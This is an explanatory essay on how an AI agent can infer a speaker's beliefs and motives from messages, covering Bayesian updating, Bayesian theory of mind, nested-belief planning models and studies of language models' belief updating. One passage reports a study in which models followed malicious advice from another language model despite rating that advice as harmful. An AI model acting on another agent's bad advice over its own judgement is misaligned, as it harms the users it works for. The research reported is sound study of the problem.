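# How an AI can infer a person's beliefs and motives from what they say, and how that changes its decisions

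## The question and the ideas it needs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. An AI system needs some version of this ability whenever it has to decide what to do about something a person has told it. For example, an AI agent (a language model that can also run commands on a computer) is about to delete some old database files when an engineer types, "Don't run that, it will break billing."

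The sentence contains an order to leave the command alone and a reason for it, the prediction that running the command will stop the company's invoices from going out. The agent could check that prediction against the code, as it would if it had found the sentence in a manual with no author. Even if it can't check the prediction, it can learn from the fact that an engineer, with her own knowledge of the system and her own priorities, saw the command and chose to write the warning when she could have kept quiet.

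The agent can learn about the world, her knowledge and her wishes from what she says. Some part of the billing software may still read the old files. She may know this because she was there for the last outage, or she may have guessed it from the word "invoice" in a file name. She may want invoices to work, or she may want to keep the files because her own project relies on them, and have mentioned billing because she thought it was the argument most likely to stop the agent.

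The agent can't settle these matters one at a time, because the answer to one changes what it can infer from the message about the others. Her warning is good evidence about the files if she has read the code. But if the agent has already confirmed that billing moved to new files last month, her warning is hardly evidence about the files, and is instead fairly good evidence that nobody told her about the move.

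People make joint inferences of this kind from much less than a sentence. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed participants an animation of a hungry student leaving his office to find a food truck. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, though none appears in the scene. People can also use someone's actions to infer facts about the world. If the student had gone round the corner and stayed there, an observer who couldn't see the far spot could have concluded that it held a truck he liked better than the Korean one. The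 agent is in a similar position, because it may be unable to see what billing reads, while the engineer may have already looked.

### Probabilities, evidence and choice

Doing this with numbers requires a few tools from probability and decision theory, which work the same way for household problems and databases.

A woman who has lost her keys thinks there is a 50% chance they are in her coat, a 30% chance they are in the kitchen and a 20% chance they are in the car. This is a probability distribution over hypotheses, which divides 100% among the possibilities she is considering. It includes how likely she thinks each alternative is, which she will need to know if her best guess is wrong. If she hasn't considered that the keys might still be in the front door, that possibility will have no share until she adds it, however much she searches the other places.

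She searches the coat thoroughly and finds nothing. The probability for the coat falls to zero, and those for the kitchen and the car stay in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 60% and 40%. The prior is the probability she gave a claim before taking the new evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Both terms are relative to a piece of evidence, so the 60% for the kitchen is the posterior for the coat search and the prior for the next evidence she gets.

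An empty coat rules a hypothesis out completely. Most evidence only leans one way, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the lean. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, so that it wins with probability 7/12. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, the rule is

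$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ means the probability of $H$ given $E$. In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio, the last fraction in the formula, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

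*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient from a group in which one person is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result is three times as likely if the patient is sick, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4. The positive result therefore raises the probability of illness from 20% to about 43%, and the patient is still more likely to be healthy. Counting people gives the same answer, because in a group of 50, 9 of the 10 sick people and 12 of the 40 healthy people test positive, so 9 of the 21 people who test positive are sick.

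A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same evidence is in two cases, and it is easy to consider only one of them. Suppose a dog barks at nine out of ten strangers who come to the door and at one out of ten family members. Its bark has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a stranger. Another dog barks at nine out of ten people, family or strangers. It barks at strangers just as often, but its ratio is 1, so its bark doesn't change the odds that a stranger is at the door. Likewise, when the engineer warns the agent, the agent needs to compare how probable her warning would be if billing were in danger with how probable it would be if billing were safe. To do this, it needs a speaker model, which is its set of probabilities for what she would say given what she knows, believes and wants.

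A related mistake is to confuse the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence. The two can be very different. According to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57% of Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, while about 8% of Americans 75 or older died that year. Similarly, even if an engineer would almost certainly object to a deletion that would break billing, her objection doesn't make it almost certain that the deletion would break billing. That probability also depends on how often deletions are dangerous and how often she objects to harmless ones.

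To decide what to do, an agent needs a posterior and also needs to know how good or bad the possible outcomes are. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard theory of rational choice recommends the act with the highest expected utility. In the main example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker is dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so its expected utility is 4, and the theory recommends taking the umbrella.

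With those values, she stops taking the umbrella when the chance of rain drops below 50%. A forecast that raises her estimate from 60% to 90% changes her belief a lot, but she still takes the umbrella. If the forecast lowers her estimate from 60% to 45%, she goes out without it.

The same encyclopedia entry shows that the sizes of the values matter too. Suppose the chance of rain is still 60% and the three outcomes keep the same order of preference, but they score 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. Leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4, because getting wet isn't as bad. So an agent that knows only that its employer prefers working billing to free disk space doesn't know enough to act on the engineer's warning. It also needs some idea of how much worse a billing failure would be than a few wasted gigabytes.

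### Evidence that comes out of somebody's head

The ideas so far would also apply to an agent that only read thermometers. A warning differs from a thermometer reading because it depends on what the speaker believes and wants, and the ability to infer these is called theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper about a chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched films of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and picked the photograph of the right solution in 21 of 24 trials. They explained this by supposing that she attributed a purpose and some knowledge to him. Researchers who study children, including Wimmer and Perner (1983), then took up the question and developed false-belief tests. In one such test, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jill puts a toy in a drawer, the toy is moved to a cupboard while she is away, and the child has to say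 where Jill will look.

Younger children consistently choose the cupboard, where the toy really is. Most children answer correctly by the end of their preschool years. The belief in the test has to be false because, when a person's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict what she will do by looking at the world and ignoring her mind. Bloom and German (2000) trace this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. For example, if a hungry person wants chocolate and correctly believes it is in the basket, an observer can predict that she will look there with or without considering her beliefs.

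The same is true of the engineer. As long as she is right about the files, an agent that has read the billing code could predict her warning without considering what she believes. But if billing has moved and nobody told her, an agent that tracks her beliefs still expects her to object, and her objection doesn't much change its confidence in what it has confirmed. An agent that tracks only the files can't explain the objection, so it may ignore her or start doubting what it has already confirmed.

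Premack and Woodruff called this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because people use them to make predictions. Both reasons apply to the agent's problem. It has to use the message and some facts about the company to infer things it can't see.

### The short answer

In theory, the agent's problem has a well-defined solution. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) treats people as roughly rational planners, who do what they believe will get them what they want. The model gives the probability of an action for any combination of beliefs and goals, and Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to infer which beliefs and goals probably led to the action someone took. In the food-truck work, Baker and his co-authors split the likelihood into what the student could see from where he stood, what he would believe after seeing it, and what he would then do. The resulting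 predictions closely matched people's judgements in two experiments. People also speak for reasons, so the approach extends to warnings, though an observer learns less about a person's effort from a typed sentence than from a walk round a building.

The inference problem is well-defined only in the sense that it has a right answer once someone has supplied the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods. In a toy world with three trucks and two parking spots, a researcher can write them all down. *MindZero* (2026), a paper on training models to infer users' goals as they work, points out that in real settings the set of hypotheses can be infinite, and that calculating the probability of each action requires planning from the point of view of each hypothetical person. Any practical system has to approximate the answer, and the approximation can be bad.

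Current language models vary widely in how well they do this. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users disputed the answers of seven models, sometimes to correct a real mistake and sometimes to push a wrong answer. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at both accepting the corrections and resisting the wrong answers. The other five were open-weight models, three of them small, so part of the difference may be a gap between stronger and weaker systems.

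A single model's abilities can also be uneven. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B could name a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predict the character's resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Llama-3.1-8B is small and now old, so its scores don't represent the state of the art. But the result shows that a system can identify what someone believes and then fail to use it, so a test of the first ability is weak evidence of the second.

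### What a system has to get right

It helps, then, to split the job into steps: hold the distribution, read the words, allow for motives, choose.

Holding the distribution means assigning probabilities to several accounts of the engineer and updating them as she says more. An observer can't confirm this from the agent's behaviour alone, because different beliefs can lead to the same action. An agent that halts the deletion might have weighed her knowledge carefully, or it might halt for anyone. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, therefore examined belief, choice policy and final action separately, in a task where a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it has to work out over five rounds. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, agreed with an ideal Bayesian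 recommender about as often as it would by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the users' actual choices, and 84% after training on the ideal recommender's own suggestions. The second kind of training improved both the model's beliefs and its ability to turn them into recommendations.

To interpret a message, the agent infers what the speaker probably knows. It has to use one consistent picture of the engineer. If it thinks she would object to any deletion, it can't also treat her objection as a sign that she has inspected this one. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested a model from 2024 for this kind of consistency. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions about actions fitted poorly with its own inferences about mental states.

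Allowing for motives means asking whether she would have typed the same thing for some other reason. If she wants the files for her own project, she might warn the agent off whether or not billing is at risk, so her warning would be weaker evidence of a risk to billing.

The agent then has to choose what to do. Besides deleting or not deleting, it can look at the code first, ask her how she knows, or defer to her, which means treating her judgement as settling the matter. The evidence on this last step is the most worrying, partly because it comes from recent models. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as avoiding scam listings and picking a safe code change, with another language model offering advice. Good advice raised success rates by about 20 percentage points on average, while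 malicious advice cut them by about 41 points, from roughly 70%. There were only 24 tasks, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. When the researchers had the models score the advised actions before taking them, every model gave harmful suggestions a negative average score and helpful ones a positive score. The models could tell bad advice from good when asked, but they often followed bad advice in the original runs.

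## How a system can keep probabilities over another person's beliefs and goals

To assign probabilities to what the engineer believes and wants, an agent needs a list of possibilities and a way to calculate how likely her behaviour would be under each one. Bayesian theory of mind, the approach behind the food-truck experiment, provides both.

### From beliefs and goals to actions

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed people animations of a maze game in which a player tries to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys are in closed boxes. An onlooker sees the maze and every move, but doesn't know which gem the player wants or where she thinks the keys are.

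The model starts with prior probabilities for the player's goal, the true contents of the boxes, and her beliefs about those contents. Her beliefs are also probabilities. For example, she might think the blue key has a two-thirds chance of being in box 1 and a one-third chance of being in box 2. The model therefore has to assign probabilities to the different sets of beliefs she might hold.

The person's beliefs change as she sees things. When she opens a box and finds it empty, the model removes from her beliefs every arrangement with a key in that box.

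Then she moves. For each possible move, the model estimates what it would cost her to reach her goal if she started that way, averaging over the arrangements she still considers possible. The Boltzmann choice rule turns these costs into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid b, g) \propto \exp\left(-\beta \, \hat{Q}_g(b, a)\right)$$

Here $a$ is a move, $b$ her belief, $g$ her goal and $\hat{Q}_g(b,a)$ the estimated cost. The number $\beta$ controls how reliably she picks the lowest-cost move. Suppose each step has a cost of 1 and she stands halfway between two boxes, one of which she needs. A step the wrong way adds two steps to her route, one out and one back. If $\beta$ is 0, she moves at random. If $\beta$ is 1.1, she steps towards the box she needs about 90% of the time. At 2.83, the value that Ying and colleagues fitted to human ratings, she does so more than 99% of the time.

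The rule allows for mistakes. If the model assumed that the person always chose perfectly, a single careless step would reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

The model averages costs across the possible arrangements, but it calculates each cost as if the player already knew that arrangement was the true one. A move whose only benefit is information therefore always counts as a waste. In this model, a player would never pay a small fee to ask where the key was, although a real person might.

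### Inferring both at once

An observer now has to go in the other direction, from the action back to the beliefs and goals. For a single action in the food-truck work, Baker and colleagues used this version of Bayes' rule:

$$P(B_0, B_1, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\; P(V \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

The letters stand for the person's beliefs before and after looking ($B_0$ and $B_1$), his desires ($D$), what he sees ($V$), the situation ($S$) and his action ($A$). The rightmost factor is the prior. The others, from right to left, give the probabilities of what he sees, what he then believes and what he does. The observer multiplies the factors for every combination and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

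A made-up case shows why the observer has to infer beliefs and goals together. A player wants either the red gem or the blue gem. The red key is in one of two boxes and the blue key is in the other, and she has an opinion about which is where. She takes a step to the left. With $\beta$ at 1.1 and equal priors, the four combinations come out like this:

| She wants | She thinks the red key is | Prior | Chance of a step left | Posterior |
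|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | On the left | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Red gem | On the right | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Blue gem | On the left | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Blue gem | On the right | 25% | 90% | 45% |

The chance that she wants the red gem is still 50%, and so is the chance that she thinks the red key is on the left. But the observer has learned from her step that two combinations of goal and belief are much more likely than the others. If he later finds out that she wants the red gem, he can be 90% sure that she thinks its key is on the left. If he had kept separate lists for goals and beliefs, he would have missed this, because the probabilities in each list did not change.

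### How quickly the list grows

Every combination of goal, situation and belief needs its own row in the table, so the number of rows grows quickly. Ying and colleagues limited this number by allowing only coarse beliefs. They divided the player's confidence into three particles, each worth one third, and considered every way of distributing them over the possible arrangements of keys. With three arrangements there are 10 such beliefs: three put all the particles on one arrangement, six split them two and one, and one spreads them evenly. Four goals, three possible true arrangements and 10 beliefs make 120 joint hypotheses.

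In general, $k$ particles over $n$ arrangements give $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ beliefs. The largest case in the experiment had nine arrangements, which gave 165 beliefs and 5,940 joint hypotheses. The program checked every hypothesis exactly, taking between 0.1 and about 20 seconds per move.

Three particles can't represent an initial fifty-fifty split between two arrangements. Ten particles over the same nine arrangements would allow beliefs in steps of 10%, but they would produce 43,758 possible beliefs and about 1.6 million joint hypotheses. A company's billing system has many more than nine relevant states, and the engineer's goal may not be on a short, fixed list like the four gems. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems need sampling, in which the program follows a limited number of hypotheses instead of checking them all.

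### Sentences about what somebody believes

The maze experiment was meant to connect this kind of inference to language. Forty-two people watched the animations and wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as that a box might contain a red key. Two larger groups, 198 people in total, then rated how likely such sentences were to be true at several points in each of 20 scenarios.

The model, LaBToM, first uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to translate an English sentence into a logical formula. The translations were right 91% of the time when the formal language had its own terms for "believes", "might" and so on, but only 42% of the time when Llama had to write out the underlying probability comparisons directly. LaBToM then checks the formula against what it has inferred about the player, using a probability threshold for each word about belief. "The player thinks the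 key might be in box 2" counts as true if she gives at least a 0.20 probability to the key being in box 2. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must".

Ying and colleagues chose these thresholds to make the model's ratings match people's, but the match doesn't determine their exact values. With three particles, the player's probability for a claim can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, so only a probability of 1 meets any threshold above 2/3. The fit therefore can't distinguish "believes" at 0.75 from "must" at 0.95, though it can distinguish both from "might".

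The ratings closely follow the player's behaviour. In one maze, she walks away from box 3. People and the model both rate the statement that she believes box 3 is empty above the midpoint, because she would probably have looked inside if she had thought the key might be there. She then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3. People and the model now lower their ratings for that statement. They also lower their ratings for the statement that she thought box 3 was empty at the start, but by less. She may have been sure of it then, or she may just have thought box 2 was a better place to look first.

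Across all the sentences, LaBToM's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, even though its prompt included people's ratings of four other sentences about the same maze and a written account of the player's moves. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23. Both are 2024 models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Ying and colleagues also tested versions of their model with parts removed. A version in which the player always knows where the keys are had a correlation of only 0.10. Another, in which the player simply moves closer to her gem without planning to fetch keys, scored 0.58 on sentences about her current beliefs but 0.07 on sentences about her initial ones. An observer needs to know the purpose of someone's route to infer what she believed before she looked.

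LaBToM evaluates what onlookers write about a silent player. If the player herself typed "There's a key in box 3", the model could translate the sentence but not explain why she typed it. LaBToM also defines knowledge as true belief, which is too loose for the agent's purposes. An engineer who confidently guessed from a file name that billing needs the old files would count as knowing it if she was right. Ying and colleagues list this as one way the model departs from human judgement, since people also consider whether a belief is justified.

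### Beliefs about beliefs

Unlike the player in the maze, who has no opinions about the people watching her, the engineer has opinions about the agent. She typed her warning because she expected the agent to delete the files, and she may have worded it to suit what she thinks the agent already knows. The agent therefore needs to represent nested beliefs, which are beliefs about someone's beliefs.

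A standard way to do this extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of someone planning a series of actions in a world that she can only partly see. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner has probabilities over states of the world, and anyone else in it is just a source of noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced those states with interactive states:

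$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Each interactive state pairs a possible state of the world ($S$) with a possible model of the other party ($M_j$). Some models describe an agent who has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally, while others describe a simple mechanism without beliefs. An agent that reads "Don't run that" could assign some probability to the message coming from an engineer who has thought about billing, and some to it coming from a script that posts the same message whenever anyone deletes a file.

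To update its probabilities, the agent goes through each interactive state in turn. It uses that state's model of the other person to predict what she would do, then predicts how the world would change given both their actions. It compares that prediction with what it has observed. It also has to consider what she might have observed and update the model's account of her beliefs, because the next prediction will depend on them.

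Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a tiger and the other a prize. A player can open a door or listen for growls, which indicate the correct side 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, a player on her own can be 97% sure that the tiger is there. If there is a second player, and the tiger may end up behind either door whenever someone opens one, she can be less sure. If she just assumes that each door has a 10% chance of being opened on any turn, the same two growls make her only about 95% sure.

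A fixed percentage like that doesn't account for the fact that the second player has been listening too. The more growls there have been, the more likely he is to be confident enough to open a door. A player who models his beliefs can anticipate this, and can also use the creak of a door, or the lack of one, to infer what he has just done.

The second player may be modelling her as well, which could lead to an endless chain of models of models. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prevent this by starting with a level-0 agent, which has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can also have beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. Baker and colleagues' observer is at level 1, and the student it watches is at level 0. An engineer who has considered what the agent believes about the files is at level 1, so the agent must be at level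 2 to model her.

If the agent considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it must solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Solving even one POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

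An agent that stops at a finite level can also fail to predict someone who reasons one level deeper. Removing the limit doesn't help, because the agent would then have to model another agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Sampling makes some of these problems manageable. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, used a particle filter, which keeps a set of concrete guesses and, after each observation, makes more copies of the guesses that made that observation likely. In their version, each guess about the other agent includes its own set of guesses, and the filter updates every layer. This concentrates computation on likely possibilities, but the number of guesses still grows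 exponentially with the number of layers. With 100 guesses per layer, two layers need 10,000 and three need a million. Their error bounds apply only to one level of nesting.

### Messages as observations

In these games, people learn about each other from growls, creaks and footsteps. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) adds messages to them. Sending a message is an action, which the sender chooses for its effect on the listener's beliefs. The listener treats the message as one more observation, whose probability depends on the sender's mind.

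In his example, you are in a hotel in Palo Alto and expect a temperature of about 60°F. Your friend Joe checks the weather and tells you it is 45. How far you should revise your estimate depends on how well informed Joe is, since his app might be set to Chicago, and on how sincere he is, since he might enjoy seeing you go out in a winter coat. It also depends on what else you can see. If Joe is putting on shorts, you have a reason to doubt him. Simplified, the update is

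$$P(s, \theta' \mid m) \propto P(m \mid \theta')\; P(\theta' \mid o, \theta)\; P(o \mid s, \theta)\; P(s, \theta)$$

where $s$ is the weather, $o$ is what Joe observed, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are Joe's state of mind before and after observing it, and $m$ is his message. The first factor on the right is the speaker model. Gmytrasiewicz fills it in with the same kind of choice rule as in the maze: Joe is more likely to send a message if he expects to benefit from it. Nothing in the formula requires Joe to be honest, and silence counts as a message too.

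A well-known puzzle that Gmytrasiewicz discusses shows that a listener can work out a date from remarks that only describe what people know. Cheryl's birthday is one of ten dates: May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but he knows that Bernard doesn't either. The 18th and 19th each appear only once in the list, so Albert can be sure of this only if the month is neither May nor June. Bernard replies that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th, because that would leave him with both July and August. Albert says that he now knows too. If the month were August, two dates would remain and he couldn't know, so the birthday is July 16.

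This framework has two gaps that matter for the engineer's warning. The first is that a level-0 listener, at the bottom of the hierarchy, has no model of the speaker and so can't infer why she said something. Gmytrasiewicz has this listener take messages literally by mixing the message's probabilities with its own in a fixed proportion, which he points out isn't a Bayesian update. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) later proposed a Bayesian procedure for this listener, approximated with a particle filter.

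The second gap is that messages in the 2020 framework convey only beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz left orders and questions for later work, and "Don't run that" is an order. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, and Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extend the inverse planning used for mazes to instructions as well as actions. A person's goals make some instructions more likely than others, just as they make some moves more likely. "Don't run that" fits many goals on its own, but fewer if the engineer has just opened the invoice dashboard.

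### What behaviour can't settle

Combining clues works when the remaining explanations predict different things, but some explanations always predict the same behavior. Suppose the engineer objects every time anyone tries to delete a file. She may hate deletions even though she knows which ones are safe, or she may want to free up disk space but wrongly believe that every deletion is dangerous. She would type the same warnings in both cases, however long the agent watched. But if the agent deleted a file that was safe to delete, she would be annoyed in the first case and pleased in the second.

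An agent could try to separate the two by showing her proof that the file is unused and seeing whether she still objects. This works only if she changes her mind when she sees good evidence. If she might not, her continued objection again has two possible explanations.

The choice rule itself has the same problem. The probability of a move depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the move's cost, so changing the sign of both doesn't change any prediction. A player who is good at reaching the red gem therefore behaves exactly like a player who wants to stay away from it and reliably picks the worst move for doing so. The second description is implausible, but the player's moves can't rule it out.

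Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity isn't enough to pick out the sensible description. In the case of the gem, the two descriptions differ only by a pair of minus signs, so neither is much simpler than the other. An observer also has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. Baker and colleagues and Ying and colleagues assume that the player usually picks good means to her ends. That is reasonable for someone walking through a small maze, but less so for someone who has thirty seconds to judge a database command.

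### Adding the person's beliefs to the model

A partial solution is to find out what the person believes from a separate source and keep those beliefs fixed while inferring what she values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the mathematics for cases where people score an AI's behaviour so that it can learn their preferences. In one of its examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball. A system that assumes the evaluators saw correctly learns that hovering in front of the ball is good, while one that accounts for their mistaken belief can credit the marks to grasping.

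Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator assigns a value to each feature, and her score for the behaviour is the sum of those values, each weighted by how much of the feature she believes was present. The behaviour's true worth is the same sum, weighted by how much of each feature was actually present.

For example, suppose she cares about grasping the ball and about scratches on the table. She believes a clip shows one grasp and one scratch, and gives it 7 points. She might value a grasp at 10 and a scratch at −3, a grasp at 7 and a scratch at 0, or a grasp at 4 and a scratch at 3. She believes a second clip shows a grasp and no scratch, and gives it 10. Only the first pair of values fits both scores. Even if the hand in the second clip was really just in front of the ball, the system can still learn the value of a grasp, because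 it accounts for what she believed she saw. It can also work out that the clip itself was worth nothing.

Lang and Forré call whatever remains undetermined the ambiguity. When any combination of values is possible, it is

$$\text{Amb} = \{\Lambda r : \mathcal{E} r = 0\}$$

Here $r$ is a change to the evaluator's values, $\mathcal{E}$ converts values into the scores she would give, and $\Lambda$ converts them into the true worth of each behaviour. The set therefore contains every difference in true worth that would not change her scores. After the first clip, the system could add a point to the value of a grasp and subtract one from the value of a scratch without changing her score, but after the second clip it can't.

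The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen can produce every combination that can really occur. Her beliefs can be wrong and still meet this condition. But if the camera angle always hides the table, she will never believe that she has seen a scratch, so the system can't learn how much she minds scratches, however many clips she scores.

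All of this requires the system to know which features she thinks in and what she believes about each clip. Lang and Forré say that nobody has such a list for a real person. They prove that a rougher model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. The method also assumes that her scores rise with what she values. If she marked down the things she liked, the system would infer the opposite of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this kind of assumption must come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

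Even so, the approach helps an agent interpret a warning. Suppose the engineer objects to the command because she has misread the path and thinks the agent is about to delete this month's invoices. The agent then learns very little from her objection about whether she needs the old files.

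## Whether language models keep and update such beliefs

In the maze program, anyone can look up the probability that the player wants the red gem, because researchers listed the hypotheses and wrote the rule for updating their probabilities. Nobody writes such a list for a language model. If the agent can form anything like a probability that the engineer has read the billing code, it developed that ability while learning to predict text, and the probability is stored somewhere among billions of numbers.

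Researchers need to test separately whether a model behaves as if it has updated a belief, whether it represents that belief, and whether the representation causes its choice. Suppose the engineer has objected to two harmless deletions, and the agent goes ahead despite her third warning. The agent is behaving as if it now considers her less reliable. To find out whether it represents her reliability, a researcher would have to look inside the model for a quantity that fell after each false alarm. That quantity might not affect the decision, so the researcher would also have to change it and see whether the agent then acted differently.

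### A task with a known right answer

To judge an update, a researcher has to know what the correct update is. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses the flight task mentioned earlier, which is small enough for a program to calculate the correct update exactly. A language model acts as assistant to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then tells the model which flight she wanted, but not why.

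Her reasons are four hidden weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means she strongly prefers cheap flights, and 0 means she doesn't care about price. There are 624 possible users, one for each combination of weights except, presumably, the one where all four are 0.

The user multiplies each feature of a flight by her weight for it, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. Suppose two flights differ only in price and stops, each scaled from 0 to 1. The cheap flight has a price of 0.2 and a stops value of 1, and the direct flight has a price of 0.6 and a stops value of 0. A user with weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops gives the cheap flight −0.7 and the direct flight −0.6, so she picks the direct one. A user with weights of −1 on price and 0 on stops gives the cheap flight −0.2 and the direct flight −0.6,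 so she picks the cheap one. If a user picks the direct flight, an observer therefore learns that she doesn't care only about price.

The ideal program, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it shifts probability towards the users who would have made that choice. On new sets of flights, it picks the flight the user wants 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It doesn't reach 100% because five choices are often consistent with several users.

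The language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both one round and five, while guessing would have scored 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, from 45% to 58%. Giving the models 30 rounds didn't help much, and neither did telling them to reason step by step. Human volunteers who played the assistant also fell short of the ideal, improving only from 39% to 47%.

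Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions that untrained models often assume everybody wants the cheapest option. This assumption fails with the simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. But when Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, the untrained models did well after seeing a single choice and then didn't improve. Most people want cheap flights, so the models were probably relying on a good prior about people in general. Anyone who looked only at their accuracy could have thought they had learned the individual user's preferences.

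### Learning from wrong guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. In one version of this training, the examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, they showed the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

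The examples with wrong guesses worked better. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, measured after the last round:

| Task | No fine-tuning | Trained on the user's true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Qiu and colleagues hypothesized that the Bayesian Assistant's guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. In the first round, nobody can know what the user wants, so an assistant that still answers correctly shows the model an answer that nothing in the conversation supports. The Bayesian Assistant always bases its guesses, right or wrong, on what the user has done so far, so a model can learn how to infer them from the conversation.

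The models saw only flights during this training, so the results for hotels and shopping suggest that they learned something more general. The shopping task is a fairly hard test because it uses descriptions of real products and a shopper's possible preferences are hard to list in full. Still, the hotel and shopping tasks have the same form as the flight task, in which someone picks from a few options and the model learns which one.

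The fine-tuned models even beat the Bayesian Assistant when the users were real people. People's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated beforehand, and the Bayesian Assistant is ideal only for the consistent users it was built for.

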